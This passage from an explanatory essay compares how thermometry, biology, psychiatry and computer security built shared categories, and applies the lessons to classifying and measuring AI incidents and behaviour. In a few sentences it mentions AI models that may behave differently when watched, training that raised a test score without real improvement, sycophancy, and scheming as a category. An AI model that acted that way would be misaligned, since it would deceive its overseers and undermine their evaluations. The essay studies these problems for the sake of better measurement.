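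The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible. But the guidance also shows why separate purposes produce separate categories. Where a sector such as energy already has equivalent reporting rules, companies would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. That saves duplicate work, but a count of Article 73 reports will leave out most serious AI incidents in that sector.

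A shared mistake is hard to detect, which is another reason for caution. If every government adopted the $1 billion threshold, no official dataset would contain the smaller cases that might show it is too high. Agreement can also take a long time. The EU's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for standards on high-risk AI, and the European Parliament reports that only one of those standards had been published by October 2026.

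Whoever writes the shared definition decides which harms appear in official statistics, and large AI developers have the most staff and money to spend on the drafting. Route Fifty reports that SB 53 changed significantly at the developers' urging before it became New York's starting point. With several ontologies, critics can consult another when one omits a harm. But developers can also lobby several governments at once, and small public-interest groups may find it easier to follow one negotiation than ten.

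The better compromise is probably to share the facts in each record and let regulators classify them under their own laws. Current forms don't allow this. The EU code calls for the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and, eventually, a root cause analysis. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official in Brussels could rarely classify an incident from the Californian form. The European form would be more useful to California, but it has no specific question about whether a person was supervising the model, and the state's cyberattack clause depends on that.

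A common record could include what the model did, who was directing it, who was harmed, what the damage cost and when the developer first had reason to suspect an incident. If California later lowered its threshold to $10 million, officials could reclassify old incidents without investigating them again. People would still have to agree on which facts to record and use judgement to apply terms such as "loss of control", but far less would depend on one definition. Crosswalks between the laws would also be easier to check, because officials could apply both sets of rules to the same records.

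The states already have a small version of this arrangement. Each state may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. The laws still define their terms separately, but the developer doesn't have to file a second report.

### What data could settle

Evidence could resolve some of these disputes. Researchers could test models trained with just above and just below 10^26 operations and count how many dangerous ones fall below the threshold. Several lawyers could classify the same 50 incidents under SB 53, and low agreement (measured by kappa) on "loss of control" would show that the term needs a definition. Researchers will also be able to compare how often developers have to correct reports filed under New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

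Other disputes are about values, and some of these are implicit in numerical limits. SB 53 sets its limits at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, which in effect equates one death or serious injury with $20 million of damage. Data can show how many incidents fall below each limit, but not whether that equivalence is right, or whether a breach of someone's fundamental rights should count when nobody dies and no property is damaged.

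Disputes over acceptable risk usually combine disagreement about how large the risk is with disagreement about how much risk to accept. Two officials may disagree about the biology test because one expects an extra attack every 50 years and the other expects one every 500. Better evidence could bring their estimates closer. But if both expect one every 500 years and only one of them would allow the model's release, more testing won't resolve their disagreement.

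## How thermometry and biology revised their categories

Better evidence can narrow a dispute only if people trust the measurements, but nobody has an independent standard for checking a test of reasoning or deception. Early thermometer makers had the same problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard.

The philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book, *Inventing Temperature*, describes how investigators solved the problem of testing a thermometer without already having one. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, break the problem into steps. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so an investigator infers it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a rule for converting heights into temperatures. Testing that rule requires comparing heights with known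 temperatures, which only a thermometer can provide.

### Fixed points

One way to start was to look for things that always have the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

People could check a candidate fixed point with a thermoscope, a tube without a numbered scale in which fluid rises as it warms. If the fluid stops at the same height in every batch of melting ice, the ice is probably always equally warm. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, but a thermoscope could also correct that sense. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

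Boiling water was a less reliable fixed point than it seemed. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained only part of this variation. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of the water inside, which then reached 112.2 °C before boiling. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one.

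The physicist Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam, whose temperature varied much less than the boiling water's. In an 1842 experiment, water at over 105 °C gave off steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. But around 1880 John Aitken found that in dust-free air, steam can cool below its usual condensing point without turning to water. According to NYU's notes, the steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty. Chang concludes that where good fixed points don't occur naturally, people have to manufacture them.

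### Which thermometer to trust

Thermometers that match at 0 °C and 100 °C can still differ in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

De Luc tried to find the right thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C, which he assumed would give 50 °C. Converted to Celsius, his mercury thermometer read about 48, his alcohol one 42 and his water one 24, so he chose mercury. But his assumption holds only if heating water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. Rival theories of heat implied that the mixture was warmer or cooler than De Luc thought, and nobody could decide between them without a reliable thermometer.

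In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is any good, instruments of that type should at least agree with each other. He varied their construction and compared the readings at high temperatures:

| What differed | Readings (°C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Glass of two mercury thermometers | 360.5 and 354.0 | 6.5 |
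| Density of the air in two air thermometers | 339.7 and 339.4 | 0.3 |
| Gas in two gas thermometers, one of them filled with air | 320.7 and 317.7 | 3.0 |

Regnault chose the air thermometer. His test is much better at ruling instruments out than at proving them right, because all air thermometers could share the same error. Two types of thermometer could also both pass and still disagree.

Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is stronger evidence. Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers to find the freezing point of mercury, and all gave results near −40 °C. He couldn't fully vouch for any one of them, but their separate faults were unlikely to have produced the same answer.

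### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest at a cold place. Under his 1854 definition, the two absolute temperatures have the same ratio as the two quantities of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

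If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, and the cold place is at 300 kelvins (about 27 °C), the hot place is at 400 kelvins (about 127 °C). Unlike Celsius, the Kelvin scale is a ratio scale.

Nobody can build such an engine, because it would have to run without friction or wasted heat. Thomson and James Joule instead forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured the change in temperature, which would be zero for an ideal gas. From this they worked out how far a thermometer filled with a real gas departs from the absolute scale. By their figures, given in NYU's notes, an air thermometer reads only about 0.4 degrees too low at 300 °C.

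Later physicists refined the correction, but its formula contained the absolute temperature they were trying to find. They used the air thermometer's reading instead, since the two were nearly equal, then corrected the thermometer and could repeat the calculation with the better readings. Suppose a thermometer always reads 1% below the true temperature T. If it reads 100, then T = 100 + 0.01T. Substituting 100 for T on the right-hand side gives 101, substituting 101 gives 101.01, and substituting 101.01 gives 101.0101. The rough starting point hardly matters, because each correction is a hundredth of the one before. The method would fail if the corrections grew, so physicists had to check that they shrank.

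Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration". At each stage, people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Touch supported the thermoscope, which supported the numbered thermometer, which supported the absolute scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal explains why this circularity isn't vicious. People can't settle what temperature is before they settle what counts as measuring it, or the other way round, but they can improve both answers together. The kelvin is now defined by a physical constant, without reference to water.

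### Repeating this for AI

In the blog post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a staff member at METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, compares thermometry with AI evaluation. The author argues that agreement between very different instruments matters because it suggests that they are all responding to one underlying cause. The author doubts that AI capability is as simple as temperature, partly because which of two models ranks higher can depend on the mix of tasks. A capability score also needs a matching measure of how hard tasks are, which has no close parallel in thermometry. The other parallels in this section are inferences.

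A test like Regnault's could check Perrier's assumption that AI systems have stable latent attributes. Researchers could write ten sycophancy tests from one recipe, varying the topics, wording and graders, and give all ten to the same model. If the scores ranged from 10% to 60%, the recipe would be like a mercury thermometer whose reading depends on its glass. Until SycEval and ELEPHANT have each passed such a test, it is hard to say how much of the difference between their Gemini results comes from measuring different behaviour and how much from unreliable instruments.

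Fixed points are harder to find for AI than for temperature. Epoch AI anchors its index to two models, much as Celsius anchored his scale to ice and boiling water. But a company can withdraw a model, while anyone can make ice. Test questions don't stay fixed either, because they can leak into training data, whereas publishing water's boiling point doesn't change it. Unlike water, some AI models may also behave differently when they are being watched.

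Models with public weights could be more lasting reference points. If evaluators stored 20 of them with their exact settings and ran every new test on all 20, they could compare the difficulty of tests written years apart. This wouldn't help much with systems far stronger than the stored ones. For those, evaluators would, like Pouillet, need several different methods that overlap with the known part of the scale.

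Thermometry also had about 250 years between the first thermometers and Kelvin's 1854 definition, and water stayed the same throughout. Developers replace AI models within months, so the models that prompted a correction may be gone before anyone can test the corrected category on them. Evaluators can at least check whether each revision of a rubric moves fewer cases to a new category than the last. If successive revisions move 20%, 8% and then 3% of cases, the categories are settling, but not if every new generation of models requires moving another 20%.

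### Similarity or descent

Biologists have changed both the boundaries of their categories and the basis for them. Carl Linnaeus's eighteenth-century system places species within genera, and genera within larger groups. For about a century after Darwin, experts built family trees largely on their own judgement of which traits mattered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021).

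Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath objected that this gave too much weight to a biologist's reputation. In their 1963 book on numerical taxonomy, they proposed to record organisms' traits, calculate overall similarity and cluster the organisms accordingly, using steps that anyone could repeat. They thought biologists knew too little about ancestry to base categories on it. The German entomologist Willi Hennig argued for classifying by ancestry. In his approach, now called cladistics, every group above the species must be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

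The two approaches can give different groups. Here are six traits of three animals, with a salamander for comparison:

| Trait | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four walking legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long bony tail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feathers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Makes most of its own body heat | No | No | No | Yes |
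| Four-chambered heart | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The crocodile matches the lizard on five traits and the bird on one, so a grouping based on similarity would put it with the lizard. But the crocodile and the bird share a more recent ancestor than either shares with the lizard. Birds have changed so much since then that the relationship is hard to see.

A cladist looks for shared novelties. Lizards and crocodiles both have teeth, four legs and a tail, but so do salamanders, so these traits probably came from a distant ancestor and are little evidence of how closely lizards and crocodiles are related. The four-chambered heart, which crocodiles share with birds, is better evidence. If crocodiles and birds are the closest pair, the heart could have evolved once, in their common ancestor, and the other five traits need one change each, for a total of six. If lizards and crocodiles are the closest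 pair, the heart needs two changes and the total is seven. Cladists using the method called parsimony choose the tree with fewer changes. A margin of one change is very thin, so real studies use far more traits, including DNA.

The zoologist Ernst Mayr accepted this family tree but still wanted to classify crocodiles with lizards as reptiles, and to give birds a group of equal rank because of their distinctive adaptations. Cladists rejected this definition of reptiles because it leaves out birds, which descend from the same common ancestor.

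Biologists largely adopted cladistics. The members of a clade share a history that no other organisms share, which helps explain why they have traits in common. For example, all mammals and no other animals have three bones in the middle ear, because they inherited them from one ancestor. Family trees have also survived new kinds of evidence. In 1967 a tree based on a single protein placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes. The researchers called this an anomaly, but most later molecular studies have supported the placement.

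Sokal and Sneath accused cladists of circular reasoning for using traits to infer clades and then using clades to interpret traits. This resembles the thermometer problem, and comparing different kinds of evidence, such as anatomy and DNA, helps in a similar way. Biologists kept the critics' demand for explicit, repeatable calculation, and some still build trees from measures of overall distance. Mayr's distinction between working out a family tree and classifying its members also remains useful. A zookeeper who needs to know which animals require heated enclosures will find "reptile" more useful than a clade that puts crocodiles with birds.

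### Family trees of AI models

Developers often build a new model from an older one's weights or data, so in *PhyloLM* Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed methods from genetics to draw family trees for 156 models. They had each model continue the beginnings of 128 lines of text, 32 times each, and compared the first four characters of the continuations.

Suppose that, for one line, model A continues with "plus" in 75% of tries and "time" in 25%, and model B does the reverse. The similarity is the sum of the products of matching shares, 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, divided by a term that makes identical models score 1, here 0.625. That gives 0.6. The distance is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. (The full formula does this for all the lines together.)

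For five models from the Mistral family, the resulting tree had the same branches as their documented history. The distances also helped to predict benchmark scores. This is good evidence that similar outputs can reveal shared origins. But the method infers descent from overall similarity, so it is closer to Sokal and Sneath's approach than to Hennig's. If a developer trains a model on another model's answers, the two may look closely related even though they share no weights. Yax and colleagues count training data as a kind of inheritance, but an evaluator looking for a flaw copied in the weights would need to distinguish shared training data from shared weights.

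AI ancestry also stops forming a tree when developers combine the weights of two models. Biology has similar cases. Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, points out that the branches of a tree never rejoin, but species can form hybrids and genes can pass between separate lineages.

Even the direction of a tree can be uncertain. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports a tree that broadly recovers the order in which developers released models, without using release dates. The paper places the root halfway along the longest path between two models, which is reliable only if all families change at similar speeds. But it also concludes from the tree that Qwen and Gemma have changed faster than Llama. Yax and colleagues left their trees unrooted, partly because they thought this suited AI models better.

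Descent is probably less informative about AI models than about animals. Inherited traits such as the crocodile's four-chambered heart change slowly, but a developer can quickly train two models with identical ancestry to behave in opposite ways, one flattering users and the other contradicting them. Family trees may be more useful for finding shared gaps in knowledge, or for keeping analysts from counting 50 slightly altered copies of one model as 50 independent observations.

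### Keeping names while groups change

By the early nineteenth century, zoologists in different countries were giving the same animals different names. In 1842, a British committee that included Charles Darwin proposed common rules, which influenced the modern International Code of Zoological Nomenclature. According to ICZN's *Introduction*, the code attaches each name, up to the level of family, to a "name-bearing type". The type of a species is one specimen or a set of specimens, the type of a genus is a species, and the type of a family is a genus.

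The type determines which group a name belongs to, but not the group's boundaries. Suppose a museum holds the type specimen of a frog named in 1820, and a biologist later shows that the frogs under that name belong to two species. The species that includes the museum's specimen keeps the name, and the other needs a different one. If a frog named in 1850 turns out to be the same species as the museum's specimen, the 1820 name is normally kept because it is older. Zoologists can set this priority rule aside when it would replace a familiar name with a forgotten one. ICZN's *Preamble* adds that none of the rules "restricts the freedom of taxonomic thought or actions".

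These rules deal with jingle by forbidding one name for two groups, and with jangle by using priority to choose between two names for one group. But the meaning of a name can still change. After a split, old records under the 1820 name may refer to either species, and someone has to check the specimens to find out which.

The code works even though biologists don't agree on what a species is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty definitions. One requires members to interbreed, which leaves out organisms that reproduce asexually. Others rely on shared ancestry or a shared way of life. Some philosophers think one definition must be correct, while others think evolution produces several kinds of species.

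Biologists can continue their work despite the disagreement partly because many species are easy to tell apart under any of these definitions. The definitions also direct attention to different processes. A biologist studying bacteria can ask how much gene exchange and natural selection each contribute to holding a group together, without first deciding which of them makes it a species. The disagreement matters more in conservation law, where the number of protected species can depend on the definition.

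AI researchers could borrow the idea of a type. They might choose an archived transcript in which a model abandons a correct sum when the user objects, and agree that "sycophancy" will always refer to the category that contains it. If experiments later showed that giving way on facts and flattering people were separate tendencies, giving way would keep the name and flattery would get a new one. A type would work less well for "scheming", because a transcript records what a model did but not why. Two teams could accept the same transcript as the type and still disagree about which other transcripts belong in its category.

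## How psychiatry and computer security agreed on shared categories

Psychiatrists have much the same difficulty with depression that AI researchers have with scheming. They can record what a patient says and does, but few diagnoses have a laboratory test that reveals the cause. For the past half-century they have mostly tried to get clinicians to agree on diagnoses first and test whether those diagnoses are valid later. Computer security specialists have an easier task because they can inspect how a faulty program works, yet they still disagree about how serious its faults are.

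### Agreement before validity

In the 1970s, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as one of a series of studies, going back to the 1950s, that found poor diagnostic agreement. There was also legal and commercial pressure. According to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*, a 1962 amendment to US drug law required prescription drugs to treat specific diseases. *Contested psychiatric ontology and feminist critique* notes that insurers were becoming reluctant to pay for long courses of psychoanalysis.

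The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with DSM-III, the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. It gave explicit criteria for each disorder and left out theories about causes. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the manual's makers also cared about validity but had little evidence, so they left validation for later. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had already proposed validating a diagnosis by checking whether the disorder runs in families, follows a typical course, responds to particular treatments and shows up in laboratory tests.

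Explicit criteria can still put very different people in one category. In DSM-5, the 2013 edition, alcohol use disorder has 11 possible symptoms, and a patient with two or three of them has a mild case. Two or three symptoms can be combined in 220 ways, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have no symptom in common.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The DSM-III field trials reported an overall kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. This overstated how well clinicians agreed, because for a third of the patients both clinicians rated the same interview. Many diagnoses also had fewer than six patients.

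*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports a harder test at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any previous diagnosis. The researchers didn't exclude patients who had several disorders at once or whose symptoms were unclear. These are some of the results, with the labels that the researchers gave them:

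| Diagnosis | Kappa | Range across sites | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One site | Good |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
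| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | −0.004 | −0.04 to 0.19 | Unacceptable |

At the Houston site, about 42% of patients had PTSD and the kappa for that diagnosis was 0.69, so if one clinician diagnosed PTSD, there was about an 82% chance that the other would too (0.42 + 0.69 × 0.58). For major depression, with a prevalence of 36% and a kappa of 0.25, the chance was only 52%.

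The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since the previous edition, so a new definition can't explain the low figure. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, suggested to Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the two clinicians may have seen the patient in different states. The trial report adds that many patients had several disorders. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, PTSD and alcohol use disorder, while another attributed every symptom to PTSD, so they would agree only on PTSD. This explanation is plausible, but if two competent clinicians can't tell whether a patient has PTSD alone or PTSD and depression, the boundary between the disorders is unclear.

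In response to the results, the task force revised or dropped the three diagnoses with "unacceptable" agreement, according to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*. Major depression, a far more widely used diagnosis, stayed in the manual.

### How high kappa should be

In the 1970s, Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist best known for DSM-III, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss called agreement satisfactory only if kappa was above 0.7. The DSM-5 researchers called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Before their results came out, the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objected to the lower standard and cited a study of children's skin lesions that described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". Alcohol use disorder's kappa of 0.40 counts as "good" on the DSM-5 scale but falls within the range described as "poor" in the skin lesion study.

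Supporters of the lower standard can reply that the older trials used easier conditions, and that doctors in other fields don't agree very well in ordinary clinics either. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* estimated that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit, but it counted alcohol use disorder among the reliable diagnoses.

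The reply is fair about the conditions, but it doesn't justify the word "good", because how much agreement is enough depends on how the diagnosis will be used. A kappa of 0.40 may be enough to decide who should have a second interview but far too low to decide who should take a drug with serious side effects. AI researchers who report kappas for incident labels would do better to give the number and the conditions under which they measured it than to call the agreement "good".

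Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries written cases to diagnose. Everyone who got a case had the same information, so changing symptoms and different interview styles could not explain their disagreements. Two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.48. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly better.

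The doctors matched the researchers' own diagnosis 94% of the time for the case of bipolar disorder, but only 37% to 54% of the time for the three cases of schizophrenia. The overall figure would presumably have been higher with fewer difficult cases. It also isn't directly comparable with the DSM-5 results, because it concerns ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification.

### Starting from mechanisms or from correlations

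The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the world's largest funder of mental health research, proposed an alternative in 2009. Its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) start from psychological functions, such as responses to threat or reward, that researchers can link to brain circuits. A researcher might use brain scans, behavioural tasks and questionnaires to study threat responses in people with PTSD, people with depression and people with neither. NIMH hoped to find causes that the DSM's categories had split up or mixed together. The Scientist's *NIMH to Steer Away from New Manual* quotes Thomas Insel, then NIMH's director, saying the project would "lay the foundation for a new classification system".

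The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) have so far changed research more than diagnosis. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the abstracts of 8,897 NIMH grants from 2003 to 2023. The share that covered several diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. These grants produced more publications than others but were less likely to lead to a patent. Perlis concludes that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC had its intended effect. But the measured trend starts six years before RDoC began, so the rise may have started without it.

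Critics quoted by McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, see RDoC as mostly a restatement of older ideas in biological psychiatry. Others have complained that it pays too little attention to poverty and inequality, especially in its early versions, according to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) starts from correlations between symptoms. Its method resembles factor analysis of benchmark scores, with patients in place of AI models and symptoms in place of tests. HiTOP has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, which combine into six broad spectra, with a general factor at the top. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of a list of disorders, so there is no need to explain why someone has two separate disorders, anxiety and depression, at once.

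McGorry and colleagues, some of whom helped develop HiTOP, report that it is more reliable and predictive than the traditional categories. They acknowledge that its dimensions come mostly from adults measured only once, and may not correspond to how an illness develops or which treatment works. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* adds that researchers lack a comprehensive, validated measure of the dimensions, so different studies may use the same name for different mixtures of symptoms. The general factor has the same weakness as its AI counterpart. Symptoms might rise and fall together because one underlying process produces them, or because hardship causes several separate problems at once.

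### Why clinics and insurers keep the old categories

*New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* finds no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves patients' outcomes. A hospital that adopted it would also have trouble getting paid, because funding in much of the world depends on ICD codes. HiTOP's developers have produced a crosswalk from their dimensions to those codes, which helps with the paperwork, but funding still depends on the old categories.

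Many clinical decisions are also yes-or-no, such as whether a doctor prescribes a drug or an insurer pays for it. McGorry and colleagues point out that dimensions can support such decisions, as with blood pressure, where doctors often use a cutoff of 140. Dimensions also allow different cutoffs for different decisions. A score that justifies a few sessions of counselling need not justify a stay in hospital. AI regulators could use ability levels like ADeLe's in the same way, with one cutoff for extra testing and a higher one for restrictions on release.

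The American Psychiatric Association now plans to combine the approaches. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) says a committee has proposed an assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across diagnoses. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that none of this establishes whether the diagnoses are valid. The objection seems right for now, because adding a section for biological markers doesn't identify any, though it provides a place for them if researchers find them.

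### When a label changes what it describes

People can change their behaviour after reading about their diagnosis, and those changes can in turn alter the category. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the "looping effect". His main example in *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, in people who had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average patient had 17. Therapists had come to expect more personalities and encouraged patients to produce them, and the larger number became part of the standard description. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting fully distinct personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

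Tsou (2025) argues in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that Hacking exaggerates how often this happens. A diagnosis of depression may well change how a person behaves, but the criteria need revising only if many people change in the same way. Some categories hardly change because they have a stable biological basis. Down syndrome, for example, involves an extra chromosome whatever people think about it.

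AI benchmarks can produce something like a loop. Suppose a test of sycophancy counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Developers train their models to hold firm, and scores improve, but many of the models now also hold firm when the user is right. Researchers would have to revise the test, and perhaps widen the category to include stubbornness. This case would meet Tsou's condition. Anthropic's experiment with fictional ethical dilemmas wouldn't, because training on similar cases improved the model's test score but not its results on separate audits. Researchers would need a new test, but could keep their definition of misbehaviour.

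The comparison fails in several ways. Hacking's patients responded to their own understanding of the label, whereas a benchmark usually changes a model because the developer retrains it to get a better score. This can happen even if the model has never encountered the word "sycophancy". The difference is smaller for models trained partly on documents about how AI should behave. Patients with multiple personality also came to fit their label more closely, while developers mostly try to move their models out of unflattering categories.

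AI researchers also have better ways to study the effect than psychiatrists do. A developer can keep a copy of a model from before the training and compare the two, and an evaluator can keep some test questions secret. Psychiatrists can't compare a patient with a copy who never heard of the diagnosis. Laimann argues in *Capricious Kinds* that the real problem with categories like Hacking's is that people react to them in ways experts don't expect. If developers disclosed which benchmarks they had trained on, evaluators could at least better predict the direction of the errors in their models' scores.

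### Three schemes for one software flaw

Computer security uses separate schemes to identify a flaw, classify it and rate it:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw a unique number, such as CVE-2020-13145.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives its type. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's web browser.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10.

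The non-profit MITRE provides the CVE numbers, and the organisation FIRST maintains CVSS. An assessor makes eight judgements, such as how the attacker reaches the target and how badly an attack would affect confidential data. A formula turns these judgements into the main CVSS score.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 people who use CVSS at work score several common flaws. One was a "stored" cross-site scripting flaw, where an attacker leaves code on a web page and it runs whenever someone visits. The official guidance counts the visit as an action by the user, but only 58% of participants did. About 60% said the damage would stay within the faulty component, although the guidance for this type of flaw treats the damage as spreading further.

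These two disagreements can change the result considerably. Suppose assessors agree on everything else about such a flaw: the attack is easy to carry out over a network, needs no account, and does limited damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data. The formula in version 3.1 then gives these scores:

| | Damage stays in the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| User must do something | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
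| User need not do anything | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of these participants gave at least one flaw a different severity rating. About 43% of the individual ratings changed.

Wunder and colleagues chose judgements that experts had described as contentious, so these figures probably overstate the average inconsistency. But Holm and Afridi, in an earlier study of mostly randomly selected flaws using an older version of CVSS, still found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

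Experience made no difference in Wunder's study, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read them. Some of the disagreement therefore seems fixable, especially if FIRST put its guidance in one document instead of three. Even people who had studied the question about whether damage spreads found it confusing, and one participant wrote that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses", so that question may need replacing.

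Another participant chose an answer that was plainly wrong because it brought the total down to a level that seemed right. A formula can't make scores objective if assessors decide on the score first. AI auditors who convert test results into severity grades could also be tempted to decide on the grade first.

### Severity is not risk

FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. A flaw that would give an attacker complete control of a machine is severe even if the machine is in a locked room with no network connection. A milder flaw in a public website may be a larger risk if criminals are already exploiting it.

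Jonathan Spring and colleagues complained in 2018 that companies often use the main CVSS score directly as a rating of risk. They also found no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula, and later criticised it for ignoring consequences for human life, for instance when a flaw is in a medical device. In Wunder's survey, 56% of participants used CVSS in their risk assessments. That can be reasonable, because severity helps in estimating risk. But only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for local conditions or changes over time, though 70% would have liked to use at least one.

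The label evidently doesn't stop people from using CVSS scores as risk rankings. A company with 10,000 flaws has to decide which to fix first, and CVSS gives each one a number. Anyone who publishes severity grades for AI failures should expect the same misuse, and could also publish an estimate of exposure, such as how many people use the affected system.

### Who maintains a scheme and how it changes

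Because the three schemes are separate, people can argue about one without disrupting the others. Two companies may give CVE-2020-13145 different scores, but both know which flaw they are discussing. A psychiatric diagnosis doesn't allow this, because its name is also the clinician's judgement. The AI Incident Database already numbers its incidents, so people could refer to an incident by its number while arguing about whether to call it "misaligned" or "misconfigured". This wouldn't settle what counts as scheming, because defining a general category is much harder than numbering a particular flaw, and the CVE scheme's success is evidence only that numbering can work.

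A shared scheme also depends on its funder. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government funding for CVE would end the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract that night. Some members of the CVE board set up a foundation to remove what they called a "single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). CISA argued against handing the programme to private bodies because they would have conflicts of interest, which is also a reasonable concern.

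The CVE program's funding now appears secure, but the contract is opaque even to board members, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. The European Union has launched its own database. A second database protects against the loss of the first, but if the two number flaws independently, someone has to keep matching the two sets of numbers.

The American Psychiatric Association has had firmer control over the DSM, whose revisions its trustees commission. The people they appoint have reached decisions in different ways. Tyrer (2018), in *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder got into DSM-III only on the chairman's casting vote. Spitzer, the chairman, was in the audience and asked Tyrer whether he didn't believe in democracy. According to *Alternative futures for the DSM revision process*, the policy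 for DSM-IV, in 1994, was to make a change only if there was enough evidence for it. That protects users from changes of fashion, but it also makes weak categories already in the manual harder to remove.

WBHM (2026) reported that the next DSM will be an online "living document" that is easier to update. Frequent updates would get evidence to clinicians sooner, but they could also make old and new records hard to compare. CVSS, which people still use in several versions at once, partly addresses this problem by starting each full record of a score with the version number, from version 3.0 onwards. AI incident records could likewise include the edition of the taxonomy that the coder used.

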